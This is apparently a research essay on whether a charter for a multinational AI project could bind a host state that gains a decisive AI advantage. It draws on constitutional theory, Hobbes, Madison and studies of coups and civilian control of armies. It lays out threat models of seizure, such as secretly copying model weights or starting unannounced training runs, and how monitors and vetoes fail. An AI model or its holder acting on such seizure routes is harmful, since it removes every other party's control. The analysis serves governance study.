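Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, identify three conditions that lasting constitutions share. The first is that the constitution limits the stakes of politics. As Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains, people who think a government threatens their property and well-being will often support unconstitutional action to stop it. If losing an election means losing everything, the losers have little reason to accept defeat. The second condition is that citizens can agree on the limits on government and act together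 when officials cross them. The third is that the constitution can adapt, because rules that suit one distribution of wealth and power may not suit the next.

Several familiar devices serve the first condition. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, study the clause in the US Constitution that requires compensation when the government takes private property. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, defend rules that constrain majorities, which critics have long called undemocratic, for the stability they bring.

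Mittal and Weingast think the American constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Peace on that issue depended on what Weingast's *American Civil War Project* calls the balance rule. Free and slave states had equal numbers in the Senate, so the South could veto any attack on slavery, and most Northern politicians did not bother to launch one. Each westward expansion threatened the balance. By Weingast's account, Congress restored it in 1820 and 1850, but another attempt at compromise failed in 1861 and the country went to war. Ordeshook nevertheless counts the Civil War as a success for the constitution. The verdict depends heavily on whether success means that the rules kept the peace or that they survived the war.

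The balance rule also shows that a self-enforcing constitution protects groups that can hurt each other. It satisfied two such groups of white politicians. Enslaved people could not join either side's challenge, and the arrangement was stable partly at their expense. States outside a joint AI project might be in a similar position.

All three conditions would probably be hard for a joint project to meet. Its members would be dividing control of something that might be worth more than everything else they own, so the stakes would rise as the work succeeded. They would have no long record of resisting encroachments together. Each of the American crises lasted at least two years, which left time to negotiate, but an intelligence explosion could upset a balance of power in months.

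### Why a ruler might want a court that could depose him

So far the ruler accepts limits because his subjects impose them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2008), gives a reason why an ambitious leader would want limits himself. The leader needs supporters to win power, and they will fight for him only if they expect a reward afterwards. But he has a commitment problem, because once he has won he can keep the money.

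In Myerson's example, an island yields its ruler 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler needs captains to beat him. Each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. If rivals come with 30 captains, a new leader does best with 30 of his own. He must promise each of them 2.5 a year, which leaves him 15. Keeping that promise has an expected present value of 100 to him. If he instead stops paying the captains and keeps the full 90 until the next challenger overthrows him, the expected present value is 360. The captains can work this out too, so they have no reason to trust his promise alone.

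The remedy depends on what the captains can do about it:

- An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, the others do not find out and go on serving him.
- A ruler with a weak court has captains who talk to one another. If he cheats one, all of them desert him at the next battle, but that may be years away, so he still expects 360 from cheating.
- A ruler with a strong court faces a challenge as soon as he loses his captains' confidence, and nobody defends him. Cheating is then worth nothing, and he prefers the 100.

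In the example, an absolute ruler cannot credibly raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit rises to about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong one. Leaders who can be deposed therefore beat those who cannot. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) reaches the related result that rulers can commit to respecting rights only by sharing power more widely than they will later wish they had, so that more people have a stake in defending the existing order.

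This is perhaps the best argument that a host would agree to real limits. Before the AI exists, the host needs other members' chips, money and engineers, and it could get them on better terms if those members could remove it from control. Myerson also finds that if the captains insist on equal shares with the leader, each recruit becomes more expensive, and in the example the equilibrium force falls from 30 to 18. A coalition of equals might similarly hesitate to admit members who would make it stronger.

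### England after 1688

The best-known historical test is the Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of many town governments, and their Tory rivals mostly went along with it. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leaders of both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, James's support collapsed, and he fled. Weingast treats the episode as an instance of his game, in which the crown robbed one group with the other's consent, then made the mistake of robbing both. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 set written limits on the king, including that he could not suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without parliament's consent.

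Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the limits placed on the English crown after 1688 were credible, and that lenders' behaviour showed it. The Stuart kings had extracted forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II had stopped payments to his bankers. After 1688 parliament controlled taxation, and many of the crown's creditors had influence there. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid around 14% on long-term loans in the early 1690s and about 3% by the 1730s. People were lending far more at much lower rates, which suggests that they had stopped expecting default.

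Economic historians have raised several objections. Gregory Clark looked at private returns on land and similar assets over three centuries and found no change around 1688, although property had supposedly become much safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after the revolution and moved with wars, which would be surprising if the constitution had reassured lenders. David Stasavage found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closer to its creditors, were in power. On his reading, lenders trusted a particular majority more than they trusted the rules. England was also collecting much more tax, which makes a government a safer borrower whatever its constitution.

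These objections weaken the claim that new rules quickly changed lenders' expectations. They do less to weaken the view that parliament had bound the crown, since kings stopped defaulting and stopped taxing without consent. But parliament managed this because it could deny the king money and had seen a king fall, not because of a document. Many of James's officers had changed sides, and William had brought an army. Desierto and Koyama, in *The political power of civil society*, model such defections and find that ordinary people's discontent topples a ruler mainly by making insiders desert him. In their model, groups that include both insiders and ordinary citizens are the most effective.

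### When the others cannot win

All of these accounts assume, like Hume, that the ruler's opponents can win if they unite. A decisive advantage makes this false by definition.

Weingast's game shows how the theory fails as *r*, the chance that a joint challenge succeeds, falls. Suppose the ruler takes from both groups, each trusts the other to join in resisting, and a ruler who fails loses 6. The groups gain from resisting if *r* is above 1/6, but the ruler is deterred only if *r* is above 1/2. Between those values, he takes from them and they resist, so the constitution has failed even though everyone is willing to defend it. Below 1/6, they submit. If *r* is zero, a clearer rule or better communication makes no difference, because it only helps the groups coordinate a challenge that cannot succeed.

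Myerson's ruler changes in a similar way if he acquires a weapon that permanently deters challengers. Honouring his promises is then worth 300 to him (15 a year forever at 5%), while cheating is worth 1,800 if he gets away with it. A weak court can no longer threaten to desert him in the next battle, which was its only threat, because there won't be one. A strong court could still restrain him if it had at least an 83% chance of removing him, but its strength came from captains he no longer needs now that he has the weapon.

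Hardin's automatic penalties depend on the same kind of need. A usurper cannot do the work of banks and clerks himself, so he suffers when they ignore him. In *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown*, Marletta says that a constitution stops binding political actors once they see that complying no longer benefits them. A host with AI that can do the work of bankers, clerks and soldiers may reach that point without any dispute having occurred.

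The theory of self-enforcing constitutions still partly applies while the asset needs people. A state may hold a decisive advantage over all other states while its leader holds none over his own officials. If he needs engineers to run the data centres and soldiers to guard them, he still depends on their willingness to obey, and their decision to obey or refuse is a coordination problem much like the one soldiers face in a coup. This protects the other members only if the officials care about the treaty. They may be happy for their own country to rule the world, provided their leader shares the proceeds with them. If the AI obeys one person and can replace the engineers and guards, only that person's own sense of right restrains him, and the theory explains little about people who keep rules purely because they think they should.

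The theory is much more useful before the asset works, while the host's partners can probably still stop the project if they act together. They should therefore respond to preparations for seizure rather than wait for seizure itself. The charter could list acts that would each end the host's supply of chips, such as copying model weights to a site that other members cannot inspect, shutting foreign staff out of a building, or starting a large training run without notice. This threat could deter the host because losing the chips would still hurt it at that stage.

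But none of these acts does much harm in itself. The host can offer an innocent explanation for each, and cutting off supplies would damage every member's investment. A member that is benefiting from the project has the same reason to accept the explanation as group B has to take the ruler's payment.

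## Can sovereignty over a decisive asset be divided?

In the models of Weingast and Myerson, a ruler keeps the rules because other people are strong enough to remove him. Jean Bodin, in the sixteenth century, and Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth, thought such a balance could not last. They held that every state has one supreme power, its sovereign, and that people who believe they have divided sovereignty among several bodies either are mistaken about who rules them or have created the conditions for civil war. A joint project's charter would attempt to divide control in this way over an asset that could overpower all the members.

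### Bodin and Hobbes against division

Bodin, a French jurist, published *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, during France's wars of religion. He defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth, and considered its first mark to be the power to make law for everyone without anyone else's consent. He thought a mixed sovereign was a contradiction, because if king, nobles and people each hold part of the lawmaking power, each can forbid what the others command, and it is unclear who has to obey whom. Ancient writers had praised Rome for mixing monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, but Bodin argued that Rome and the other supposed examples each had a single sovereign. In Rome it was the people, who held final authority even though the consuls and the senate handled daily government.

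Bodin thought a sovereign could delegate the work of governing as widely as he liked and remain sovereign, because he could take it back. He would probably have ignored the committee seats in Forethought's plan and asked who can change the rules without anyone else's permission. Formally nobody can, since major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but in practice whoever hosts the data centres may be able to. Bodin thought a sovereign ought to honour his contracts with his subjects, but that no one on earth had the right to make him.

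The second part of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), written after the English Civil War, contains the best-known attack on divided power. In chapter 17, Hobbes argues that people cannot live in peace just by agreeing to, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words" and nobody can safely keep a promise that others are free to break. Joining a small group does not help much, because when there are only a few parties, a small gain in strength on one side can be enough for victory, and this encourages an attack. A group is large enough for safety only when the odds are too unclear to tempt its enemy. A project with nine members and one rapidly improving AI system would do poorly on this test.

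In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the main powers of government are useless if they are divided. A court without soldiers cannot enforce its judgments, and a ruler who cannot raise money cannot keep soldiers. He says that command of the armed forces is enough to make someone sovereign, without any further appointment. He blames the English Civil War on a widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers.

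Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that a king whom an assembly can limit is not sovereign, because the assembly is (chapter 19). His example is Sparta, where the kings led the armies but magistrates called ephors ruled. Anyone who wants to reduce a sovereign's power must therefore submit to a greater power that can limit it (chapter 20). If the laws are to bind the sovereign, someone must be able to judge whether he has broken them and punish him, and that judge becomes the real sovereign. The judge then needs a judge too, "and so continually without end" (chapter 29), unless the series stops at someone whom nobody limits.

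In a joint project, a board strong enough to punish the host would itself be a new danger. MacAskill and Hadshar raise this problem about a project that becomes a world government. Hobbes accepted the danger because he thought the worst that any government does to its people in general is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he believed that all governments short of absolute ones tend to break down into civil war, and that people should therefore submit to an absolute one.

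Some of Hobbes's own examples weaken his argument. In chapter 29 of Leviathan, he warns kings not to accept limits they hope to shake off later, because foreign powers will help their subjects hold them to their promises. The Pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French backed the barons against King John. Hobbes lists this as a disease of the state, but it also means outsiders sometimes did enforce limits on a sovereign. No outsider could enforce limits on the holder of a decisive advantage.

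### Where the regress can stop

When Hobbes speaks of a power that can limit the sovereign, he may mean the right to overrule him or the strength to stop him, and the regress differs depending on which he means.

If the issue is who has the right to decide, a rule can end the regress without giving one person final authority over everything. A constitution might give taxes to one body, pardons to another and disputes between them to a court, so that each has the last word only in its own area. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that a system like that of the United States may escape Hobbes's dilemma in this way, provided its rules settle every case and the power to enforce follows the power to decide. Forethought's plan does not clearly meet the second condition, because the members would share the votes but much of the means of enforcement would be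 inside the host's borders.

According to *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law*, separate branches can check one another inside a unified state, where some body has final authority over each function, but no plausible equivalent exists between states. A court that rules against a president can usually rely on the same police and civil service as the president does, while an arbitration panel that rules against the host of a joint project has neither.

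If Hobbes's argument is about strength, it assumes that anyone who can limit a ruler must be stronger than him overall. But a parliament may be able to deny a king money while the king can dissolve the parliament, and neither is stronger overall. Hobbes knew of such arrangements and predicted that they would fail. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he says that when one body raises money, another commands the army and the laws need the consent of three, the result is three independent factions. He compares this to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, with a head, arms and stomach of his own.

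English history supports both views of whether mutual limits on military power can hold. King and parliament went to war in 1642, partly over who commanded the militia. After 1689 they divided control of the army in a way that lasted. The crown commanded it, while parliament paid for it and usually renewed the law on military discipline for only a year at a time.

Hobbes's assumption that strength forms a ranking with one party at the top is doubtful for ordinary states, but it is true of a state that has already seized a decisive asset. Mutual limits are then impossible, because that state ranks above every other party.

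### Harrington, Locke and Montesquieu

Hobbes had dismissed law without a sword as mere words. Five years later, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), James Harrington replied that a sword "without an hand" is "but cold iron". The hand is the army, which depends on landowners for food. He therefore thought that political power follows property. If one man owns about three-quarters of the land, the state will be an absolute monarchy. If the nobles own that much, they will share power with the king, and if the people do, the state will become a republic. Harrington attributed the English Civil War to a century and a half in which land had passed from the crown and the great nobles to smaller owners, so that the old constitution no longer matched the distribution of land.

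Harrington's remedy was to limit the size of estates, so that nobody could own enough to support an army against the rest. He also gave the senate the right to propose laws and a popular assembly the right to accept or reject them. He compared this to two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The cake rule works without a judge because the girl who cuts cannot grab both pieces. The limit on estates was meant to prevent the same kind of seizure in politics.

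Harrington's theory suggests that the members of a joint project should worry less about votes than about who owns the chips, the power stations and the factories that supply them. This is good advice while the host depends on other people's property. But if the asset lets its holder take the factories or build its own, force will determine who owns property, the reverse of what Harrington claimed.

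In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke disputes Hobbes's comparison between absolute rule and the lack of any government. He says it would be foolish to guard against polecats and foxes and then think it safe to be devoured by lions. He argues that a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one person who commands 100,000 men is much worse off than a man exposed to 100,000 separate individuals (section 137). Hobbes's argument for concentrating power to escape violence is therefore weakest when power is most concentrated.

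In Locke's theory, the people entrust power to the government and may take it back if it betrays the trust. No earthly judge can decide whether it has, so the people judge for themselves and, if necessary, "appeal to heaven", meaning they fight. This ends the regress by leaving the last judgment outside the government. Hobbes had objected in chapter 18 of Leviathan that a dispute nobody can judge goes back to being settled by force. Locke accepts this but expects few revolts, because people put up with a good deal before they take up arms and one injured man cannot overturn a government by himself.

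A right to fight is of little use to people who are certain to lose, and Locke saw part of this problem. He writes in section 220 that telling people they may act once tyranny is complete amounts to telling them to become slaves first and look after their freedom later. He holds that they have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. For the members of a joint project, only the right to prevent it would have much practical value.

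In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wanted to prevent abuse inside the government by having power check power. In his account of England, he distinguishes the power to enact a measure from the power to block one. A king who can only veto laws cannot rule through his veto, but he can stop the legislature from taking over his office. Montesquieu likewise divided control of the army. The executive should command it, but the legislature should vote the money and troops each year and be able to disband a standing army at any time. He wanted soldiers to live among the citizens, without separate camps or barracks, so that attacking the public would mean attacking their neighbours.

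His checks on the army depend on time and people. The legislature's annual vote restrains a commander whose soldiers go home if they are not paid, but it would not restrain the holder of an asset that became self-sufficient between two votes.

### Madison on written limits

The framers of the American constitution tried to turn these ideas into working rules. James Madison, one of its main drafters, defended it in *The Federalist*, essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius. The framers agreed with Montesquieu that tyranny means having all legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands. But they thought a strict separation of these powers on paper would not hold up in practice, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*.

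*The Federalist 48*, by Publius, takes its evidence from states whose constitutions already had written limits. Virginia's constitution required the three departments to stay separate, but the legislature controlled the pay of judges and executive officers, and whether some of them stayed in office. They were therefore too dependent on the legislature to resist when it took over their work, and it could give whatever it did the form of a law. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, complained of the legislature that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one.

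Pennsylvania had gone further and created a council to check whether its constitution had been kept. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had flagrantly violated the constitution. It had passed many bills without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury and varied judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed. Some of these violations were due to the war with Britain, but Publius thought most were not. The executive had broken rules too. Publius suggested that it took more risks because it was a committee, whose members could each avoid personal responsibility. Projects that plan to rely on a board could have the same problem.

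These violations happened in small republics with regular elections, and a monitoring body documented them. Knowing about a breach was not enough when the injured departments depended on the one responsible. The legislature's vague powers also gave it an advantage, because it could disguise an intrusion as ordinary lawmaking. A host with broad day-to-day authority over a project would have the same advantage.

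In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison looks for a stronger safeguard than written limits on power. Each department must have both "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The Virginian judge who resents the legislature but depends on it for his salary lacks the means. A president who has a veto but owes his job to the legislature has little motive to use it. Madison therefore wants each department to have as little say as possible in the appointment and pay of the others' officials. Officials' ambition will then lead them to defend their own offices, which benefits the public even if none of them is especially virtuous.

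He admits that the departments cannot have equal power to defend themselves. The legislature is naturally strongest in a republic, so he would divide it into two chambers and strengthen the executive. He doubts that an absolute executive veto would be safe or sufficient, because an executive might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might treacherously abuse it in extraordinary ones. A member's veto over a joint project could fail in both ways. Small members might be afraid to annoy the host over a minor breach, and one of them might use its veto in a crisis to extract concessions from everyone else.

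Madison adds that a large republic contains so many interests that a majority will seldom unite to oppress the rest. A joint project would have few members, and in Forethought's version one of them would have most of the votes. It would be more like Rhode Island outside the union, where Madison expected factions to oppress one another until they called for an independent power to rule them.

He argues that even stronger individuals accept a government that protects the weak, because they are unsure how long their own position will last. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* recounts a similar argument from Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon says that people agree to be just because they cannot do wrong with impunity and fear becoming victims themselves. Someone with the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, would lack that reason, as would a host that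 was sure of a permanent lead. Socrates answers that justice is worth having anyway, but a treaty's drafters could hardly rely on every future government to agree.

### The army and the militias

Vetoes, separate elections and fixed salaries are legal checks, so they stop an official only if other officials treat his unlawful acts as void. When opponents of the Constitution asked what would happen if the new federal government raised an army and ignored the law, Madison answered with a calculation in *The Federalist 46* (1788).

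He assumes that no country can keep a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population, or a twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, this meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. He sets against them a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, fighting for their liberties under state-appointed officers. That is about 17 to 20 militiamen for each regular soldier, so on numbers alone the army would lose unless each soldier could match at least that many.

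Madison thought organization mattered as well as numbers. He thought armed citizens alone might not be able to overthrow the European monarchies. The American states could "collect the national will" because people trusted their governments, which could correspond, make plans and direct the militia. In terms of Weingast's model, the states solved the coordination problem and the militia made a joint challenge likely to succeed.

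Hamilton was less impressed by militias. In number 25 of *The Federalist Papers* he warned that relying on them for national defence had nearly lost the country its independence, since only a regular army could keep up a war against another one. Hamilton was discussing war with a foreign power, while Madison was discussing a government that attacks its own people. But if Hamilton is right about the value of training, a militia that outnumbers the army by 17 or 20 to one gives less protection than the ratio suggests.

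Each of Madison's assumptions may fail for a decisive asset. A country could keep only a small share of its people in the army because soldiers need food and pay and can't farm while they serve. Machines would not be subject to that limit. Madison also expected a long warning. He mocked the idea that the states would watch a military build-up for years and "continue to supply the materials" until it burst on their own heads. Yet members of a joint project would do something similar if they sent chips, money and engineers, in what they considered cooperation, to build an asset that might later overpower them.

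### Dividing authority and dividing force

Madison's essays contain two separate schemes. *The Federalist 51* divides authority, the right to make or block decisions. *The Federalist 46* relies on a division of force, in which no party is strong enough to defeat the others combined. A state can have one without the other, as the table shows.

| | One party holds the force | Several parties hold force |
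|---|---|---|
| **One party has the authority** | Hobbes's commonwealth | A king who claims full power over barons with their own castles |
| **Several parties have authority** | A joint project whose working computers are all under the host's guard | Madison's United States in 1788 |

Hobbes thought that only the first of these arrangements was stable, because authority and force would otherwise separate. Madison's reply is most convincing for the last, where each state had votes in the union and soldiers at home. The joint project in the lower left, whose members share the authority but not the force, matters most here.

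The later United States seems to show that Madison's constitution can keep authority divided even when the federal government has far more force than the states. Madison defended that division by arguing that the states could outmatch a federal army, which stopped being true long ago. The federal government now has more than a million active troops with weapons that no state can match, and the president can call the states' National Guard into federal service. Yet Congress still refuses presidents money, courts still rule against them, and presidents who lose elections have so far left office.

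That is strong evidence that rules can be useful even when not every party has its own army, but it does not show that rules work without any dispersed power. The American government's force consists of people, and a president who wanted to rule unlawfully would need many of them to cooperate. Their possible refusal restrains a president, which is part of what Madison relied on the militias to do. Madison also saw the government's dependence on the people as a restraint, though he thought experience had shown the need for additional precautions.

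His argument therefore still holds without the militias if the central force needs many people who might refuse, but not if one member controls an asset that needs very few people to operate it. He wrote that the provision for defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". Votes and vetoes do not meet that standard against an attacker who can ignore them without consequence.

A charter can also forbid too much. In *Federalist* No. 41, Madison argues that constitutional barriers against the impulse of self-preservation are worse than useless, because they make it necessary to violate the constitution. Hobbes gives an example in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*. The Athenians made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis, and Solon evaded the law by pretending to be mad. If a joint project's charter barred the host from using the AI even when the host believed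 it was about to be attacked, the host would probably break the rule, and each justified breach would make the next one easier.

### Where the sovereign gets her strength

The philosopher Jean Hampton found a weakness in Hobbes's account of the ruler's coercive power. In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), she asks how people who cannot trust one another could create an all-powerful ruler. Signing a contract does not give the ruler any soldiers. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* lecture notes call it "very strange" that Hobbes made so little effort to explain how the agreement gives the ruler actual force.

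Zenzinger's *Critical Notice* of the book sets out Hampton's explanation. People first have to choose a ruler. Each would like the job but would rather someone else have it than have no ruler, so they can settle on one through repeated ballots. The new sovereign then needs people to catch criminals and police the streets. Everyone benefits from this work but would prefer that others take the risks.

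Hampton compares the second problem to Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a boggy meadow. In a simplified version, two of three neighbours are enough to do the work. A neighbour who works alone wastes her effort, and if both the others are helping, she can stay at home and enjoy the result. She does best to help when exactly one other person has agreed to, because her work then makes the difference. Similarly, a sovereign needs enough enforcers rather than everybody, and people have reason to join when their help will be decisive. Zenzinger doubts that this works in Hobbes's violent world, where many people are too short-sighted to make such calculations. He thinks the prudent might have to set up the government themselves and force the others into it.

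If Hampton is right that a sovereign's power depends on its subjects, Hobbes cannot have the absolute ruler he wants. He describes what she calls an "alienation contract", in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people give up to the sovereign their right to settle their own disputes and defend themselves. But Hobbes also lets subjects keep a right to save their own lives. They must therefore go on judging whether it is safe to obey, and the sovereign is powerful only while enough of them decide that it is. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) describes the relationship between ruler and people implied by Hobbes's absolutist argument as one of master and slave. Hampton thought a ruler was better understood as an agent whom the people employ and can dismiss.

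Even Morrison, a legal theorist who holds that law is the command of a sovereign, identifies the sovereign by a convention. The sovereign is the source of the signals that a population has become locked into following. If the population stopped following them, the sovereign's commands would have no force.

Hampton's objection refutes Hobbes's claim that supreme power must be unlimited. A ruler's power over his subjects comes partly from them, so they can limit him in turn, and the chain of limits can end with the people at the bottom. The objection does not show that rulers are easy to dismiss. Subjects may fail to coordinate, and a ruler needs the obedience of his enforcers, who may benefit from his rule, rather than the obedience of everyone.

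The possibility that people will refuse an order restrains a ruler more when he needs more of them. Suppose an unlawful order needs everyone in a group to cooperate, and each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing. With 100 people, the chance that all obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1%. With ten it is about 60%, and with two about 90%. Real refusals are not independent, since people copy one another, and a ruler can often replace those who refuse. But the calculation shows why an asset that needs only a few loyal operators is more dangerous than an army of the same strength.

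If the asset can eventually operate without anyone's cooperation, Hampton's objection no longer applies. The holder would have what Hobbes's sovereign only appeared to have, the power to coerce people without depending on them. The other members of the project could not dismiss the holder as their agent, because withdrawing their cooperation would not reduce the holder's power.

The members could try to create the missing dependence, for instance by building the system so that it runs only when several of them take part. The host would then need their consent, much as Hampton's sovereign needs her enforcers, until it could run or rebuild the system without them.

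## Why do armies that could seize power usually obey?

Hampton's sovereign depends on enforcers who might refuse to serve. An army has most of the weapons, so it could also replace the sovereign. Yet in most countries and most years, armies obey unarmed ministers. Civilian control of armies is the longest-running case of unarmed people governing armed ones, so it should be some guide to whether rules can restrain a party that could break them.

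The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the puzzle its usual name in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996). He asked how an army can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. A government needs an army strong enough to win wars, but such an army may turn on the government that built it. Similarly, the members of a joint project want an AI system powerful enough to be worth building and a host that uses it only as they have agreed.

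### How often armies seize power

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) is the best-known count of coups. (Jonathan Powell is not the Powell who studies commitment problems.) They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 states, and 227 of the attempts succeeded.

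By 2023 Powell and Thyne's dataset contained 491 coup attempts, of which 245 had succeeded, still almost exactly half. On 29 August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions for the following weeks. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

The 491 attempts occurred over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an average country has about a 4% chance of an attempt each year and a 2% chance of a successful coup. A steady 2% risk would give a 64% chance of at least one successful coup in fifty years. But the risk varies widely between countries. Bolivia had 23 attempts and Argentina 20, while South Africa has had none since 1950. Armies nearly always obey in any given year, but only some countries can count on this for generations.

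Plotters choose their moment, so a success rate of about 50% doesn't mean that a typical army would have an even chance. If plotters judged their odds correctly and acted only when an attempt was worth the risk, their break-even chance (the lowest chance of success that would justify an attempt) would average no more than about 50%. But many of them may be overconfident, or may act because obeying has become dangerous. Idi Amin overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his command.

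Coup plotters often promise to hand power back. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups in eight African countries between August 2020 and November 2025. Mali's junta postponed elections indefinitely, and the juntas in Burkina Faso and Niger gave themselves at least five more years. In Gabon, the coup's leader won an election with 94.85% of the vote. These cases weaken the hope that whoever seizes a decisive asset will later give it up.

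### Professional ethos

The best-known explanation for obedience is that officers believe they ought to obey. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington compared officers to doctors and lawyers, who also have a specialised skill, a duty to a client and a sense of belonging to a distinct body. He argued that officers would come to see politics as somebody else's job if civilians let them run purely military affairs, an arrangement he called "objective control". He contrasted this with filling the officer corps with supporters of one party or class, which makes the army loyal to that faction rather than to the state.

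According to the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*, Huntington's wider theory led him to predict that liberal Americans would distrust the military too much to build the forces they needed against the Soviet Union, unless the country's ideology changed. The United States built those forces and kept them for four decades, and Feaver later argued that Americans had remained liberal. This counts against Huntington's account of what a professional army needs from society, though officers may still have obeyed for the reason he gave.

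The sociologist Morris Janowitz objected in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that nobody can keep military and political matters apart. An officer who manages nuclear weapons or fights a limited war makes political judgments every day. To keep the military obedient to civilians, Janowitz relied on officers sharing the values of their society and staying in close contact with it. Feaver thinks this is very close to Huntington's answer, because both depend on what officers believe about their profession.

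Samuel Finer raised a more damaging objection in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). Professional officers may come to see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government in office, and conclude that they must save the nation from the government. Finer therefore thought officers also needed to believe in civilian supremacy. Chile's army had a long reputation for professionalism when it overthrew President Allende in 1973. Huntington's defenders could reply that an army which stages a coup is not truly professional, but that would make the theory circular, because obedience would be part of the definition of professionalism.

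Feaver criticised this reliance on professionalism in 1996. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) concedes that he may have been right more in theory than in practice. Norms probably do matter, but they are hard to measure before a crisis, and other members of a joint project would be trusting the norms of another country's officials.

### Monitoring and punishment

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains obedience without relying on belief. It treats civilians as employers and soldiers as employees who may "work" or "shirk". Shirking rarely means a coup. A general who dislikes a planned intervention might exaggerate how many troops it needs, leak the plan or carry it out slowly. He weighs what he would gain against how likely civilians are to catch him and how they would punish him. Feaver argued that American generals resisted civilian policy more openly in the 1990s because their views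 differed more from the president's and they feared punishment less.

The model works well for disputes within a system that everyone accepts. Suppose an officer would gain 4 by ignoring an order, inspectors catch half of all such cases, and he would lose 10 if dismissed. His expected loss from disobeying is 5, which is more than he would gain, so he obeys. But dismissal hurts him only if his colleagues stop taking his orders. If the chance that they will stop is below 80%, his expected loss is less than 4, and he does better by disobeying.

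President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951, during the Korean War, after the general had publicly challenged his policy. Truman had no separate force to remove him. MacArthur went home because his successor took command and the staff obeyed the new commander. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes civilian control as a chain of delegation from the public to the government and from the government to the army. Because the army has the weapons, the government's punishments work only while most people in the army accept civilian control.

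### Pay and concessions

Governments can also use pay to discourage coups. In *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Latin for "who guards the guards?"), Besley and Robinson (2010) model a government that decides how strong an army to build, knowing that a stronger one might later stage a coup. If the government can commit to future pay, it can offer soldiers enough to make keeping their jobs better than risking a coup. Otherwise, it has a reason to keep the army weak.

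Under the break-even test, the government must offer the officers more as the army gets stronger. Suppose they gain 20 from a successful coup and lose 20 from a failed one. If their chance of success is 70%, a coup is worth 8 on average, so the government must offer at least that much. At 90% it must offer 16, and at 100% it must offer 20, the whole value of ruling the country. Something similar happened in Rome in AD 193, when the emperor's guard killed the emperor and auctioned the throne. The winner promised each guardsman 25,000 sesterces and ruled for about nine weeks before a general with a larger army replaced him.

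In NBER's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni study a ruling elite that needs soldiers to repress everyone else. They describe a powerful army as both useful and dangerous to such an elite, since it may set up a regime of its own. They also find a commitment problem when a democracy replaces the elite. The new government wants to pay the soldiers to stay in barracks, but the soldiers expect it to shrink the army as soon as it safely can. The government must therefore make costly concessions at once or face a high risk of a coup.

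After Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, the new government prosecuted officers for crimes committed under the dictatorship. Some units mutinied at Easter 1987, and within weeks Congress passed a law that shielded most of the accused. The government survived, but the soldiers had forced it to change the law.

A foreign enemy can also make soldiers more loyal, because officers who seize power must then fight that enemy themselves, perhaps with a divided army. A state with a decisive advantage would not face such a threat, so its soldiers would lack this reason to obey.

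### Rival forces

Rulers who doubt their army's loyalty often build a second one. In "Coup-Proofing" (1999), James Quinlivan described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave sensitive commands to relatives or members of their own sect, set up armed forces outside the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. The second force only has to hold the capital long enough for a coup to lose momentum, even if it could not defeat the whole army.

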